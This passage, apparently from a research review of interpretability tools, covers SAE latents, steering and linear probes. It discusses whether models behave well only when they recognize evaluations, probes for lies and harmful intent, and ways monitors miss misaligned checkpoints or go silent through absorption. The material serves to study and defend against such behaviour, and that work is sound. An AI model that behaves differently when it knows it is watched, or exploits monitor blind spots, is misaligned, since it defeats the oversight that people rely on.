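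Comparisons of this kind need a control model with similar training, because different kinds of fine-tuning move a model partly in the same direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine. A single shared axis made up about 52 percent of each shift's length, which alone contributes 0.52², or about 0.27, to every cosine. Even with this axis removed, traits with opposite effects on behavior did not have opposite directions. Training a model to be kind therefore does not necessarily move it backwards along the "cruelty" direction.

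The method used to compare two models can also create apparent differences between them. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a decoder direction for each. Early crosscoders found many latents that seemed to exist in only one model. Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up that traced some of these to the training penalty, which added up the lengths of the two decoder directions. A latent that writes with length 1 in both models therefore had a penalty of 2, while a latent that writes with length 1 in only one model had a penalty of 1. Joining the two directions into one vector and penalizing its length instead reduces the shared latent's penalty to √2, and in the follow-up experiment this version found no latents exclusive to one model.

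### Directions in laboratories' own assessments

Anthropic has used directions to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training, and that SAE latents related to evaluations became more active. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit these representations and measure the effect in honeypot scenarios (situations that tempt a model to misbehave) and in longer audits.

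If the model behaves worse after researchers inhibit features linked to recognizing a test, it may have been behaving better because it recognized the test. But steering can also damage behavior in general, so the decline has to be larger than the one caused by equally large changes along unrelated directions. If behavior stays the same, the model may still recognize the test through features that the researchers did not inhibit.

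Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAE features and directions for emotions, among other methods, to analyze the model's activations during misaligned behavior. Outsiders cannot repeat these analyses without access to the models.

A preliminary Anthropic report from November 2025, summarized by Shi and colleagues, describes steering against a single refusal latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1 percent of them when the prompts expressed a harmful purpose. Steering against the latent brought accuracy back up to 93 percent. This is strong evidence that the latent plays a causal role in how the model answers those questions, but the report has no broad test of what else the steering changed.

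### Probes for lies and harmful requests

A linear probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation. Nghiem and colleagues cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), whose linear probes matched medium-sized language models at detecting high-stakes interactions.

The main difficulty with detecting lies is labeling the training examples, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses MASK, a benchmark with separate questions about what the model believes. The researchers train on a dishonest answer only if the model answered correctly when asked for its belief. This excludes many mistakes, but a probe could still learn to detect the circumstances in which the model lied instead of the lying itself.

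The label on an SAE latent is even weaker evidence. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. A latent that responds to stories about con men would be correctly labeled "deception" even in a model that never lies.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts of kinds not found in the training data. Probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

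Other comparisons have produced similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in conditions that might favor them: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of input. The probes did better than logistic regression on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

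Shi and colleagues give average AxBench steering scores of 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.165 for SAE latents, but better selection of latents later closed much of this gap.

### The case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses

Marks objected in the discussion of the DeepMind results that probes on even a perfect SAE might not outperform probes on raw activations. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the concepts are. A simpler reason to expect probes on raw activations to do better is that an SAE loses some information when it computes its latents from those activations.

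A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on several failed applications as well as known flaws in SAEs, and that a good set of concepts should at least have come close. The reply is reasonable for anyone who hoped that SAEs would list all of a model's concepts. Marks expected less and regards SAEs as a form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

Marks prefers to use latents to correct a model when no labelled data separate the wanted property from the unwanted one. Shi and colleagues describe a classifier trained to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person examined the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier, which was built on Pythia-70M, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, while removing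 55 random latents had no effect. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive, but still thinks the approach could help where no such simple fix exists.

Wang and colleagues say their SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. They also call their case relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehavior and had prompts that triggered it. The DeepMind researchers in the discussion accept that SAEs can suggest hypotheses, but are unsure whether they do so better than methods that need no access to a model's activations.

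Some uses of directions avoid the dispute because they make no claim about the network. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) finds the topics in a collection of documents by counting active SAE latents instead of words. Across eight datasets, a language-model judge consistently preferred these topics to those from word-based methods. The method requires only that some latents describe texts well, whether or not the model uses them.

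### Predicting a robot's failures

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, and 51.6 percent of the attempts succeeded. They trained a linear classifier to predict, during each attempt, whether it would succeed.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 with SAE latents and 0.80 with raw activations, where 0.5 is guessing. To see whether warnings would come in time, the researchers restarted the simulation from saved states and estimated when recovery became almost impossible. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for SAE latents and 0.65 for raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. A sensitive alarm caught 88 percent of failures in time but also went off in 64 percent of successful attempts. A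 less sensitive alarm caught 33 percent of failures in time and went off in 14 percent of successful attempts.

This result does not show that the network has learned to predict its own failures. The baseline was a guess that ignored the input. Success rates ranged from 12 to 80 percent across tasks, so a classifier that only recognized the task would beat that baseline. The activations also came from layer 0, at the start of the network, so the classifier may have used only what the camera showed. A better baseline would receive the task and the images.

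The same problem affects individual latents. Of the 30 attempts that most strongly activated latent 480, 29 failed. Its descriptions mention a robot arm near a moka pot, and the task of putting two moka pots on a stove has a 12 percent success rate, so about 26 of 30 random attempts at it would fail anyway. This comparison is inexact because the 30 attempts came from four tasks. In a fairer test, the latents' descriptions predicted when the latents were active in new clips with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions.

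### When no direction turns up

A direction that passes the right tests shows that a network represents a property. Failing to find such a direction is harder to interpret, because the search may have used the wrong labels, layer or type of decoder.

An SAE latent can even be silent exactly where its feature is present. Let w₁ stand for "begins with S" and w₂ for "is the word *short*", at right angles and each with strength 1. The word "short" always has both features, so its activation vector is w₁ + w₂. An SAE could use one latent for each feature, with a total activity of 2. But it could also let latent 1 read along w₁ − w₂ and latent 2 write w₁ + w₂:

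1. For any other word that begins with S, latent 1 reads 1 and rebuilds w₁.
2. For "short", latent 1 reads ⟨w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₂⟩ = 0, and latent 2 rebuilds the whole vector alone.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Total activity for "short" falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if the penalty counts the length of the decoder direction, so training can favor this solution. Shi and colleagues call the effect absorption and describe a real case in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words that begin with S does not respond to "short". Anyone who monitored that latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

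Monitors can also fail when the model changes. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random-forest monitor on their smaller models and applied it to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where it missed every dangerous checkpoint. A linear version missed 34.5 percent. After they refitted the monitor on the larger model's data, it missed 16.4 percent, so the information was already present in the larger model. They could not get reliable results for models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

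A claim that a network lacks a property therefore needs a positive control. The same method must find the property in models where researchers have deliberately planted it. Even if it succeeds in 20 out of 20 such models, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to properties stored in the same way as the planted ones, and a trait that a model acquired gradually over months of training may be stored differently.
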